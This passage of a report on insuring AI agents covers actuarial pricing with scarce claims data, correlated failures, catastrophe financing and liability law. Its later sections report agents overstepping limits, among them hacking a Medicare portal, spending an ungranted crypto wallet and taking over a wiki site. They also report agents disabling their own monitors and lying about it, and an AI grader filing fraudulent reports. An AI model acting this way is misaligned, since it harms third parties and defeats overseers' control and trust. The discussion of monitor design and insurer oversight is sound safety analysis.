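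The comparison is imperfect because a fence leaves a robot with only a few possible movements, while permissions can leave an agent with many possible actions. The refund agent may approve the wrong customers, refuse the right ones or reveal someone's address while staying within its permissions. Its role caps the money it can pay out, but not the damages a court might award for revealing the address. The insurer still needs tests to find out how often these failures happen.

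### When tests mislead

An insurer will misprice an agent if the test doesn't match the agent's actual work. Suppose the invoice agent makes errors on 0.5% of printed invoices and 5% of handwritten ones. If 5% of the test invoices are handwritten, the overall error rate is about 0.7%. But if the factory buys from many small workshops and 30% of its invoices are handwritten, the real rate is about 1.9%. The expected loss is then more than two and a half times what the insurer calculated, even though the agent's error rate on each type of invoice is the same as in the test.

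The same behaviour can also mean different things in different jobs. In coding, having many risky actions in the log tends to signal trouble. Tests of the trace method on customer service tasks showed that an agent could fail by doing too little, because the rules had blocked it from acting. A formula fitted to coding agents would have rated some of those failures as safe.

Developers may also tune an agent to the test. AIUC's staff help a company fix weaknesses before they run the technical tests. This is useful if the fixes work in general, but a developer could block only the attacks it expects and remain exposed to slightly different ones. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the company decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. The company also chooses its auditor. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which model versions and tools the audit covered,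 since the certificate may not apply to the agent they use.

An insurer can make it harder to tune agents to the test by keeping some test cases secret and changing them often. It can also compare test results with later claims. If certified agents cause as many claims as uncertified ones, the test isn't measuring the risk the insurer covers.

Even an honest, realistic test can become outdated as soon as the agent or its use changes. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC lists changes that should lead to a new assessment, including a new model version, different instructions, an additional tool, a higher spending limit and a new group of customers. AIUC usually recommends repeating only the tests that the change affects. This is cheaper than starting again, but someone has to identify those tests, and a new model could affect all of them.

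*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* suggests that the policy should state whether it covers losses under a new model version, and that a major upgrade should trigger a new underwriting decision or a different premium. Without such a clause, the insurer bears the cost of the change until the next test. If an update doubles the invoice agent's error rate the day after a quarterly test, the factory's expected loss rises by $9,000 before the next one. With annual tests, it would rise by $36,000, as much as the insurer had expected to pay for the whole year.

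## Which losses can the available data not yet price?

Insurers can't yet use the available data to price rare, severe losses from AI agents, or failures that affect many businesses at once. They have too few claims, no reliable measure of how much businesses use agents, and records that go out of date quickly. More data would help with all three problems, but one faulty model could still cause losses at thousands of policyholders in the same week.

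### How many claims does an insurer need?

Actuaries often want about 1,082 claims before they estimate a claim rate from those claims alone. Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, a textbook chapter, show where the number comes from. Suppose an insurer expects *n* claims, which arrive independently of one another. About 90% of the time, the actual count will fall within 1.645 × √*n* of the expected one. The actuary wants that margin to be no more than 5% of *n*:

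1.645 × √*n* = 0.05 × *n*, so *n* = (1.645 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,082.

If 1% of insured agents cause a claim each year, an insurer needs about 108,200 agent-years to observe about 1,082 claims. An agent-year is one agent at work for one year.

The 5% and the 90% are matters of judgement. An insurer that accepts an estimate within 30% of the true rate, nine times out of ten, needs only 30 claims. But in the earlier example of a $2,900 premium, claims 30% above the estimate would leave the insurer $300 short on every policy.

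An insurer needs more claims to estimate their cost than to estimate their frequency, because claims also vary in size. If the standard deviation of claim sizes (the usual measure of their spread) is twice the average claim, the insurer needs five times as many claims, or 5,410. The 1,076 robot claims in the Ohio study are nearly enough to estimate frequency but far too few to estimate cost, because six of them made up almost half the total cost. Actuaries often cap large claims so that they need fewer of them, but they then have to price the part above the cap some other way.

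An insurer with fewer claims gives them partial weight:

weight = √(claims observed ÷ claims needed).

With 43 claims, the weight given to the claims data is √(43 ÷ 1,082), or about 20%. Suppose the insurer estimates an expected loss of $5,000 per agent from those claims and $10,000 from other information. Ignoring differences in claim size, its combined estimate is 0.2 × $5,000 + 0.8 × $10,000 = $9,000.

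Insurers pricing workers' compensation for a carpenter can draw on the rate they already charge. AI agents have no established rate, so insurers would have to rely mostly on test results or on claims against people who do the same work. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* reports that no histories of closed AI-agent claims exist yet, and it uses 31 public cases to estimate how much incidents cost.

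### What a clean record proves

Suppose 1,000 agents work for a year without a single claim. If each had a 0.3% chance of causing one, a clean year like this would still happen about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

By the usual 95% standard, the clean record rules out annual claim rates above about 0.3% per agent, but not lower ones. At $2 million a claim, the expected loss could be as high as 0.003 × $2 million = $6,000 per agent each year, but it could also be $60. An insurer that charges for the worst case may lose every careful customer, while one that treats the clean record as proof of safety may charge almost nothing for a serious risk.

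Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects that never appeared in a trial. They call it the rule of three, because the upper limit on the side effect's rate is about three divided by the number of patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harm, as well as how many patients took part and for how long.

Thoroughness matters just as much with agents. Trout and colleagues point out that a failing agent often keeps producing plausible wrong answers instead of crashing. A business may have a clean record because nobody has checked the agent's work.

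The rule also treats every agent-year as a separate trial. If a thousand agents run the same model for one year, an insurer has 1,000 agent-years of data on ordinary mistakes but only one year of data on failures that affect all the agents.

Sharing claims data could largely solve the data shortage for common losses. An insurer with 55 claims would give them a weight of about 23%, but 20 such insurers together would have 1,100 claims, enough for full weight. Several large cyber insurers founded CyberAcuView in 2021 to analyse their combined data. An exemption in US antitrust law allows insurers to pool claims data, so Trout and colleagues blame competition for insurers' reluctance to share. An insurer that has seen more claims than its rivals can pick out the better customers, and it would lose that advantage by sharing.

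The pooled claims also have to be comparable. Insurers would learn little about agents that trade shares from a thousand claims involving agents that handle refunds, so they would need common categories for an agent's job, its permissions and the type of loss it caused.

Mandatory reporting could add severe incidents to the data that never become public because many lawsuits end in private settlements. Better forensics would help insurers sort claims by cause. But these measures would not produce enough data on the rarest losses. If an agent has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a particular disaster, collecting 1,082 claims would take about 10.8 million agent-years of comparable work.

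### Counting incidents without counting use

Public records of AI incidents are growing, but they are a poor guide to the risk of a business that uses agents. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which such businesses barely appear. These businesses may have had few serious failures, or they may have kept their failures quiet.

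Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help underwriters price AI risk, examined 357 incidents reported between about April 2025 and March 2026. For 329 of them, she found no standard cybersecurity precaution that would have helped (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Her result is a good reason not to rely on a cyber questionnaire when underwriting an agent, but it can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many tasks went well.

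Suppose a database receives 100 incident reports about AI agents one year and 200 the next. The rate of reported incidents doubled if businesses used agents for a million tasks in each year, but halved if they used them for a million tasks in the first year and four million in the second. Drug regulators face a similar problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells companies not to work out how common a side effect is from the rate of such reports.

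Trout and colleagues tried to supply the missing denominator. They wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven, and built one index of incidents and another of use for 2023 to 2025. The incident index averages four series:

- generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports and volunteers
- OpenAI's figures for content complaints, moderation and child-safety reports
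- Anthropic's figures for banned accounts and child-safety reports
- 173 lawsuits over generative AI, from a database at George Washington University.

The usage index combines the number of Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access to models. Spending has double weight because the other series mostly reflect consumers. The researchers set each series to 1 in 2023 where they had data for that year, so the indices measure growth rather than an absolute rate.

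By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to about 20% of the 2023 level. To see whether this depended on a few sources, the researchers recalculated the ratio with every possible combination of one or two series removed. It fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception relied on the two companies' own disclosures, which have very little data for 2023.

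The 45 versions share most of their data, so they amount to much less than 45 separate confirmations. The researchers also compared individual series, with very different results:

| Incidents | Use | Period | Fall in incidents per unit of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined index | Combined index | 2023–2025 | 80% |
| Public incident reports | Business spending on models | 2023–2025 | 91% |
| Lawsuits | Business spending on models | 2023–2025 | 88% |
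| OpenAI's moderation and reports | Daily ChatGPT messages | 2024–2025 | 12.5% |

Only the last comparison takes both figures from the same company, but it covers just one year. OpenAI may also have found more violations because it looked harder.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge several biases in the index. Journalists may report more incidents when AI is in the news and fewer once it becomes routine. The researchers suspect that growing underreporting is the larger effect, which would make the technology look safer than it is. The company figures include harm that the companies prevented, which probably makes the technology look more dangerous than it is. Some models now process far more text for each answer, which inflates the measure of use. Because the researchers have only three years of data, they describe the result as a direction and not a statistically established trend.

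The index probably shows that use has grown faster than publicly visible incidents. That is encouraging for an insurer but incomplete, because the index mixes banned accounts with lawsuits and has no dollar amounts. An 80% fall in incident frequency would not reduce total losses if the average incident became five times as expensive.

Some recent cases have been expensive. In 2022, the best-known failure was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, which it blamed on false statements in Google's AI search results.

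An insurer can also lose money while agents become safer. In these figures, use rose about 19-fold and incidents almost fourfold, so a policyholder whose use grew at the same pace would have nearly four times as many incidents. If the premium were based on revenue, which hardly changed, the insurer would collect about the same amount but pay far more claims.

Mandatory reporting could improve the count of severe incidents, but it wouldn't measure how much agents are used. The EU's AI Act requires serious incidents involving high-risk systems to be reported, though much of that data will be visible only to regulators. Shared claims data is more promising, because insurers know how many policies they sold and how many claims followed. They would also need usage figures from model providers or cloud companies. Better forensics would add little, because investigating a failed task doesn't show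 how many others succeeded.

### Claims on last year's model

A robot arm can run the same program for ten years, so an insurer covering 100 of them can accumulate 1,000 robot-years of experience with essentially the same machine. If 100 AI agents receive a new model every six months, the insurer gets only 50 agent-years of experience with each version.

Suppose neither group has any losses. The rule of three then puts the upper limit on the annual claim rate at 0.3% for the arms and 6% for the latest version of the agents. At $2 million a claim, the expected annual loss could be as high as $6,000 for an arm and $120,000 for an agent. This comparison assumes that experience with an old model is useless for pricing a new one, which is too pessimistic.

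A fairer assumption is that old claims gradually become less useful. If an insurer receives 100 claims a year and each becomes half as useful every six months, its whole history will never be worth more than about 72 new claims. If claims took ten years to lose half their value, as they might for a robot arm, the history could eventually be worth more than 1,400. An insurer of agents therefore needs many policies at the same time, because it can't build up data over many years as an insurer of robots can.

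Some changes to AI models are too brief for annual claims data to capture. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made one of its models flatter users excessively, then withdrew it about a week later. Trout and colleagues note that claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, and much of it will be out of date by then.

Data on the cost of a loss should stay useful longer than data on its frequency. If an agent leaks 10,000 medical records, the hospital has to notify the same number of patients whichever model was responsible. Old claims are therefore still a fair guide to that cost, but not to how often next year's model will leak records.

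An agent's controls may also change more slowly than its model. A shop might keep the same $200 cap on the agent's refunds through five model versions. If an insurer groups claims by the agent's job and permissions, as *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* recommends, some of its claims history will remain useful after an upgrade.

This reply works well for limits that other software enforces, such as the refund cap. It is weaker for instructions to the agent, because a new model may follow them differently, and for human review, because people may check less carefully once an agent seems reliable.

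A more capable model may get past a barrier that stopped the previous one. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Businesses may also remove limits because a new model works well.

Rapid change in AI agents helps insurers by giving hidden defects less time to cause losses, since developers often replace a faulty version within months. Some toxic chemicals, by contrast, harmed people for decades before the claims arrived.

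Of the proposed remedies, better forensics would help most with ageing data. An insurer that knows a loss came from an old model's error can give that claim less weight once the model is replaced, but a loss caused by an unnecessary administrator login is still relevant to every agent with such a login.

The cause of a loss can be hard to find. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li, an actuary, describes how the open-source agent OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Li notes that it was not easy to reconstruct what the agent did or why, because it left a thin audit trail and might not behave the same way twice.

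An investigator could rerun the same instructions on the underlying model without the developer's added software. If the error reappears, the model is probably at fault. But the provider may have retired that version, and the web page that misled the agent may have changed. The business therefore has to record the model version, the inputs and every tool call while the agent is working. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers require a structured report before they settle a major claim. Lawyers may resist such reports, as they often do after a data breach.

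Shared claims data would help if it arrived quickly and identified the model version, because several insurers together could gather enough claims before the next upgrade. If the law required prompt reporting of severe incidents, insurers could also learn of them sooner than through their own claims. Even with both measures, data on older models would not describe a newly released one.

### One failure, thousands of claims

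Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. The figure comes from the companies' share of the market for business access to models, so it only approximates how many agents depend on each company. But it is high enough that an insurer with thousands of customers will almost certainly have many who rely on the same provider.

Agents share other weak points. Three companies provide about 60% of cloud computing, and researchers have found a flaw that could expose customer data through every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. A court ruling that expands liability could also make thousands of policies more expensive at once. In the 1980s, unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse.

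*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* gives a formula for the risk that remains when one failure can affect every policyholder. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss approaches:

*q* × (1 − *q*) × (*C* − *O*)²

Here *q* is the yearly chance of the common failure, *C* is the average loss per policyholder if it happens, and *O* is the average loss in an ordinary year. The number of policies doesn't appear in the formula, so selling more policies can't reduce this part of the risk.

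Suppose the common failure has a 1% chance each year and costs each policyholder $1 million, compared with $10,000 in an ordinary year. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance:

√(0.01 × 0.99) × ($1,000,000 − $10,000) ≈ $98,500.

If each policyholder instead had a separate 1% chance of the $1 million loss, the average would become much more predictable as the insurer grew:

| Policies sold | Standard deviation per policy, separate failures | Standard deviation per policy, common failure |
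|---|---|---|
| 1 | $98,500 | $98,500 |
| 100 | $9,850 | $98,500 |
| 10,000 | $985 | $98,500 |

The expected loss is $19,900 per policy in both cases. With 10,000 policies, the insurer would need $199 million a year to cover average claims. In a year with a common failure, it would owe $10 billion, or about 50 years of average claims.

To survive that year, the insurer would need roughly $980,000 of capital per policy. If investors wanted an 8% return, that capital would cost $78,400 a year. The premium for a policy that pays at most $1 million would then be nearly $100,000 before expenses, about five times the expected loss.

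An insurer could spread its customers across providers. If it split them evenly among three, each with an independent 1% chance of failure, the standard deviation would fall to about $56,900. Lowering it further would require more providers.

Customers can also keep a second provider's model ready in case the first one fails. This works well for an outage but doesn't help if the first model has already sent thousands of wrong payments.

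Nobody can estimate the 1% yearly chance of a common failure from claims, because three years without one are consistent with a chance as high as 63%. Trout and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated attacks that could spread across many agents, but that none has caused a major loss so far.

Insurers therefore can't use shared claims data to estimate how likely a common failure is. Data on shared dependencies would be more useful. If insurers knew how many of their customers used each model, cloud service and tool, they could estimate how much one failure would cost, but nobody tracks this systematically. Mandatory reporting of near misses would show how failures might spread. Forensics could establish whether 5,000 claims had the same cause. Even with all this information, the losses would happen at the same time, so someone would have to limit them or find enough money to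 pay for them.

### Who could pay for a common failure?

Insurers now control the risk mainly with exclusions and low limits. If a policy excluded failures of the underlying model, policyholders would bear the whole loss when a model they share fails.

A sublimit is a lower limit that a policy sets for one kind of loss. In the example, a $100,000 sublimit for common failures would cut the insurer's worst year from $10 billion to $1 billion, and the standard deviation from about $98,500 to $9,000. Each policyholder would still face $900,000 of uninsured loss. Both methods make the insurer's risk manageable by leaving most of it with businesses that can't fix the model.

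Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from investors, but they wouldn't supply the missing data. An insurer might sell $500 million of bonds and place the money in a trust. Investors earn a high rate of interest, but if a defined disaster happens, they lose some or all of their money and the insurer uses it to pay claims. Trout and colleagues put such bonds at only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market. Investors in an AI bond would also need an estimate of the risk, and developers know far more about their models than investors do.

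Trout and colleagues also suggest a mutual insurer for the companies that develop the most advanced models. Like FM, it would be owned by its policyholders. Its members would have good reason to inspect one another because each would help pay for the others' disasters. They could also pay for safety research that no single company would fund.

A mutual insurer for AI developers would have few members, which is a serious weakness. If three equal members shared a $10 billion loss, each would owe about $3.3 billion. A flaw common to all their models would cause losses for every member at once, and a disaster at one company could damage the others' finances just when the mutual needed their money.

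### What nuclear and terrorism insurance showed

Nuclear insurance shows that insurers can sometimes price a rare disaster with very little loss data. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers had estimated one serious incident every 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the period estimated one every 20,000. For 100 reactors, that means one incident every four years by the insurers' estimate and one every 200 years by the government's. Trout and colleagues report that a later study found the insurers had the right order of magnitude, and they credit the insurers' engineers and site inspections for part of that accuracy.

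The nuclear insurance precedent supports using engineering judgement where claims data are missing, but an estimate of the right order of magnitude can still be several times too high or too low. Reactors were also easier to assess than AI agents in some respects, because insurers' engineers could visit every plant and a reactor's design doesn't change every few months.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear operators realised how much of their potential loss was uninsured. They set up an institute to inspect plants, accredit training and share incident data, and an industry mutual insurer backed it with premium discounts. Serious incidents later declined, and insurers kept more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers. The inspections probably contributed, though other safety changes after the accident make their effect hard to isolate.

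A separate scheme, the Price-Anderson Act, covers damage to the public from a US nuclear accident. Ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear operators together cover roughly the next $13 billion, and the government covers losses beyond that. Private companies pay first, which gives them a reason to prevent accidents, and insurers know the most they can lose.

Terrorism insurance shows what can happen without such an arrangement. Before 11 September 2001, insurers covered terrorism in many policies without pricing the risk. After the attacks, they began excluding it. Airlines and builders whose loans required the cover could no longer get it, which grounded flights and halted major construction projects until the government intervened.

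The US government then created a programme to share future terrorism losses, and insurers returned. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it led to moral hazard. They report that the Price-Anderson scheme, by contrast, has earned the government a modest amount of money.

They expect private insurers to manage AI catastrophes that cost up to the low tens of billions of dollars, but to offer almost no cover for those above $50 billion. A government that agreed in advance to pay for the largest losses could charge for the promise and require safety measures and incident reports in return. It could also share summary results from classified tests of AI models, which private insurers cannot run themselves.

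## Could insurers oversee deployed AI agents?

Insurers could oversee many ordinary uses of AI agents, because a business that wants cover has to accept the insurer's conditions. But they can't impose conditions on a business that buys no insurance, and they have little reason to prevent harm that nobody has to pay for. Incidents at OpenAI in 2026 suggest that a company may not learn what its agents did until months later, and its insurer may find out even later.

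An AI agent works just as well without insurance, so losing cover matters only if a law, a lender or a customer requires it, as some buyers of Chinese robots do. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for certifying high-risk AI systems, makes the boldest case for insurers but overstates their influence. It argues that insurance is more powerful than regulation alone, because insurers could make uncertified systems "commercially unusable" by denying them cover.

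### What an insurer could demand

| Power | Use with a robot cell | Possible use with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Turn down a plant with no guard around the arm | Turn down an agent that has an administrator's login it doesn't need |
| Price | Charge more if the sprinklers are poor | Charge less if the payment system caps what the agent can spend |
| Require safeguards | Insist on an interlocked gate | Insist that a person approves payments and permanent deletions |
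| Monitor | Send an engineer once a year | Receive a continuous record of the agent's actions and model version |
| Investigate | Examine the damaged machine | Reconstruct the agent's actions from logs |
| Cancel or suspend | Suspend breakdown cover for a dangerous machine | Suspend cover if the model changes without notice |

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests basing premiums on a measured level of agency, so that a more autonomous system in a sensitive field would cost more to insure unless it had strong safeguards. An insurer would also need to look at the agent's permissions, because a highly autonomous agent that can only read published research may be a smaller risk than a simple one that can pay invoices.

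Permission limits also have to cover more than the agent's own accounts. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 26 June 2026, an OpenAI model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and used the money in it to complete a task. A spending cap on OpenAI's accounts wouldn't have stopped a payment from someone else's wallet. An insurer worried about this would also have to require network controls that limit the agent to a list of permitted systems.

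Human approval is expensive and hard to sustain. Suppose an agent takes 200 irreversible actions a day, and an employee who costs $60 an hour spends two minutes checking each one. Over 250 working days, the checks cost $100,000. If 199 of the 200 actions are fine, the employee may soon approve them without reading them. An insurer could measure how well the checks work by having the business insert 20 wrong actions a month. If the employee catches 12, the insurer should set the premium on the assumption that approval stops about 60% of errors.

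Logs help an insurer only if the agent can't change them. One method is to send every request through a separate system, which records it using an account the agent can't access. Each entry can include a short code computed from the entry before it, so that if someone edits an old entry, the code in the next one no longer matches. The business can then send copies to another company. Keeping copies elsewhere matters because OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own systems during internal tests and sometimes tried to hide what they had done, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026).

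A policy can require the business to report changes to the agent's model, tools or instructions, but an insurer may not want to depend on the business remembering. Trout and colleagues suggest that model providers and cloud companies supply this information directly to insurers. Their records could show which model version a customer uses, whether it has switched off content filters, which tools the agent calls, and whether the agent stops for human approval. Until insurers have such partnerships, Trout and colleagues recommend frequent two-round audits, with time between rounds to fix problems. A business that doesn't fix them would pay more or lose its cover.

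The providers' records would be useful but not neutral. If a policy excludes failures of the underlying model, whether the insurer pays may depend on data from the provider, which has reasons to blame the customer's setup. Customers may also object to an insurer seeing confidential requests, so Trout and colleagues propose sharing only anonymised totals about what an agent produces.

When an agent goes wrong, the insurer could also help stop it. Cyber insurers run 24-hour hotlines and send lawyers and technical investigators to companies under attack. An equivalent team for agents would isolate the system, return it to a safe state and find the fault before the agent repeated the error. Investigators would then ask why the business gave the agent that job and whether managers had ignored warnings from earlier tests.

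An insurer that could block an agent's next action would have far more control than one that could only suspend or cancel cover. Suspending cover doesn't stop the agent, and many US states require weeks of notice before an insurer can cancel an established business policy.

### Harbor's plan to block bad decisions

Harbor, a San Francisco startup, wants that kind of control. Its plan, described in Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026), has five steps:

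1. Find every agent a company runs.
2. Measure the operational, security and regulatory risk of each one.
3. Check every decision against the company's own rules, and block those that break them.
4. Measure the agent again whenever its model, tools or data change.
5. Insure the risk that remains.

Harbor argues that insurers have a strong incentive to measure carefully and make the controls work because they pay for losses. Harbor's clients are regulated businesses, including banks, in Europe and the Americas.

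The plan addresses two weaknesses of an annual inspection, since Harbor would notice changes as they happened and could prevent a loss as well as record it. But checking decisions against a company's rules catches only the mistakes that someone thought to forbid, so it would miss an agent that picks the worse of two approved suppliers.

Harbor's incentives also depend on how much of each loss it bears. Hinton reports that the company wants to use its own money to cover the remaining risk. But its $10 million of funding, which also has to pay for staff and software, would not cover one claim at Armilla's $25 million limit. Other insurers would probably have to carry most of the risk from large policies.

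An insurer that can block actions may also block too many. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 payments a year, each wrong payment costs $2,000, and each blocked payment costs the customer $40 to check (all invented):

| | Loose rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Payments blocked | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Wrong payments caught | 50 | 70 |
| Losses prevented | $100,000 | $140,000 |
| Cost of checking | $40,000 | $240,000 |

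The loose rule saves $60,000 overall, while the strict one costs $100,000 more than it saves. An insurer that covers every wrong payment but pays for none of the checking would still prefer the strict rule. Customers can avoid the strict rule by choosing a less demanding insurer, but that insurer may be too lax.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed both public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Emails that the government released in November show how slowly the news travelled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates:

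- **19 June:** An internal agent, asked to research medical spending, failed to get non-public data from one government body and then hacked the Medicare statistics portal.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team recorded the breach, which it had found in a review of billions of past test and training runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public.
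- **11 September:** Staff found the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** The agency confirmed the weakness in its portal.

The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or passwords.

An insurer would have known nothing in June, because OpenAI apparently didn't know either. The insurers of OpenAI's business customers would never have dealt with this agent, since it was an internal one without the usual safeguards of a public model. Only an insurer that covered OpenAI's own research and testing would have had a chance of preventing the breach.

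That insurer could have required OpenAI to keep agents off the live internet during tests, a simple precaution that OpenAI has since adopted. According to Forlini, the company now also monitors all its test traffic and all traffic from reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. But the insurer would have needed to see the danger in advance, and OpenAI's records might not have helped. Most of the 19 incidents it had disclosed by mid-October happened in May or June, and it found or disclosed them months later.

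From 12 August, an insurer could have used a notice clause to get the victim told sooner. Liability policies commonly require prompt notice of anything that might lead to a claim, but the usual penalty for not giving it is that the insurer may refuse to pay that claim, which matters little to a company that expects none. A stronger clause could require the policyholder to tell the victim within 72 hours of finding a breach, and raise the deductible if it didn't. Australia would then have heard by 15 August, 26 days before the email.

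Even a strict clause relies on the policyholder to report honestly. In a separate incident, a large group of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki site, and the company confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. Fortune (2026) reported that unnamed employees had known for weeks and said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The company now publishes reports under a disclosure framework it introduced in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

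Public authorities have stronger powers to obtain evidence than insurers do. After OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face in July, a group of state attorneys general wrote that OpenAI may have broken state and federal law and asked it to preserve evidence (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). The letter was a request, but the attorneys general can sue. An insurer has only the rights in its contract, and none against a company it doesn't cover.

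### The agents that weakened their own monitors

In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases that bear on an insurer's power to monitor agents. In the first, on 3 October, an agent repairing a testing system had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched the company's Slack history. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agent treated that instruction as a reason to disable automatic alerts to the security team.

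In the second case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent removed a program's monitor to make the program match another one, then told the user it hadn't. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

OpenAI is still trying to find out whether its models tend to evade monitoring or merely follow instructions too eagerly. The answer matters to an insurer because a tendency to evade monitoring would affect every customer using the same model. But the insurer doesn't need to wait for the answer, because in both cases the agent had enough access to weaken a safeguard meant to monitor it, and an inspector could have found that access beforehand.

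A monitor that reports only trouble is also a poor design, because its silence could mean either that the agent is behaving well or that the monitor has been disabled. A robot arm is a better model, because it stops when the worker lets go of the switch on the teach pendant. An agent's access could similarly depend on a regular signal from the monitor. If a separate machine checked for the signal every minute and withdrew the agent's passwords after two missed signals, the agent could work unmonitored for only about two minutes.

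The signal wouldn't have helped in the first case, where the monitor may have kept running while its alerts reached no one. To catch that failure, the business would have to trigger a forbidden but harmless action at random times and check that a person receives the alert. An insurer could ask for the results, much as it might ask for proof that a smoke detector had been tested.

Many monitors are AI models, which creates another weakness. Forlini describes an agent that bypassed access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The AI model grading the agent's work marked some of the responses correct. In another case, on 6 October, an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found. An insurer should therefore ask whether anything other than a similar model checks the monitor.

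OpenAI published the two monitoring cases on 20 October, about two weeks after they happened. That was much faster than the Medicare disclosure, but an insurer receiving the monitor's signal could have learned within minutes that the monitor was missing.

### Harm that nobody pays for

Liability insurers care about harm to other people because courts can make their policyholders pay for it. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a California working group on AI policy, arguing that insurance probably won't work without liability. The group's draft report had suggested that insurance alone would make companies pay for the harm they cause.

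The deleted database from the earlier example shows why. The factory lost $550,000, but suppose its contract with the software company caps damages at the annual fee of $60,000, as software contracts often do. If the chance of the accident is 10% a year, the expected harm is $55,000 a year, but the software company's insurer expects to pay only $6,000. A $5,000 safeguard that halves the chance would prevent $27,500 of expected harm but save the insurer only $3,000, so the insurer has no financial reason to require it. The factory's own insurer might want the safeguard, but it has no contract with the software company.

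The history of workplace insurance partly supports the argument. In the early 1900s, US states clarified employers' liability and made workers' compensation insurance compulsory. Trout and colleagues report that injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, and partly credit insurers' inspectors and safety engineers. Machines also became safer over those years, so we can't tell from these figures how much the insurers contributed.

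A firm can avoid an insurer's pressure even when the law makes it liable. A startup with too few assets to pay a large judgment may skip insurance. A very large company may pay its own losses or set up a captive, which is an insurer it owns. The company still has a reason to avoid losses it can afford, but no outsider with money at stake checks its judgement. The largest losses would exceed its assets too, leaving it in the same position as the startup.

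### What the law makes companies pay for

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive will give insurers more reason to care about some AI harms. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless.

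Several of the rules match conditions that an insurer might set for agents. A maker can be liable for a defect introduced by its own software update, which gives its insurer a reason to ask about updates. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence once the injured person has a plausible case, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. A company that kept no useful logs may also struggle to rebut a claim. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the product, so a model provider may be liable for a defective model inside someone else's agent.

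The directive leaves out much of the harm that business agents are likely to cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A technician whose shoulder was crushed because of defective robot software could claim, but the factory with the deleted database could not, because it is a company and the records were business data. The directive also doesn't require anyone to buy insurance.

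The European Commission withdrew a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over carelessness with AI. The European Parliament declined to challenge the withdrawal, according to Tech Policy Press. Victims whose losses the product rules don't cover must therefore rely on contracts and each country's ordinary law.

In the United States, responsibility for an agent's mistake depends mainly on contracts and state law. Courts have mostly declined to treat software as a product, though sometimes they do, as in *Holbrook*. Third parties usually can't recover purely financial losses by suing for negligence. Executives and analysts told Reuters in August that companies were still unsure who is liable when an agent causes a loss, according to Claims Journal.

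Recent state laws add reporting duties more than liability. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI companies to report their technology's risks and the safeguards against them. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) contrasts it with SB 1047, an earlier bill that emphasized liability more and was vetoed by the governor. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, a small sum for a leading AI company. The reports it requires could still help an insurer decide what to ask.

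### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report from the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, recommends strict liability for some AI harms, which means a company pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care. It also recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI and larger punitive damages for catastrophic risks that nobody can insure.

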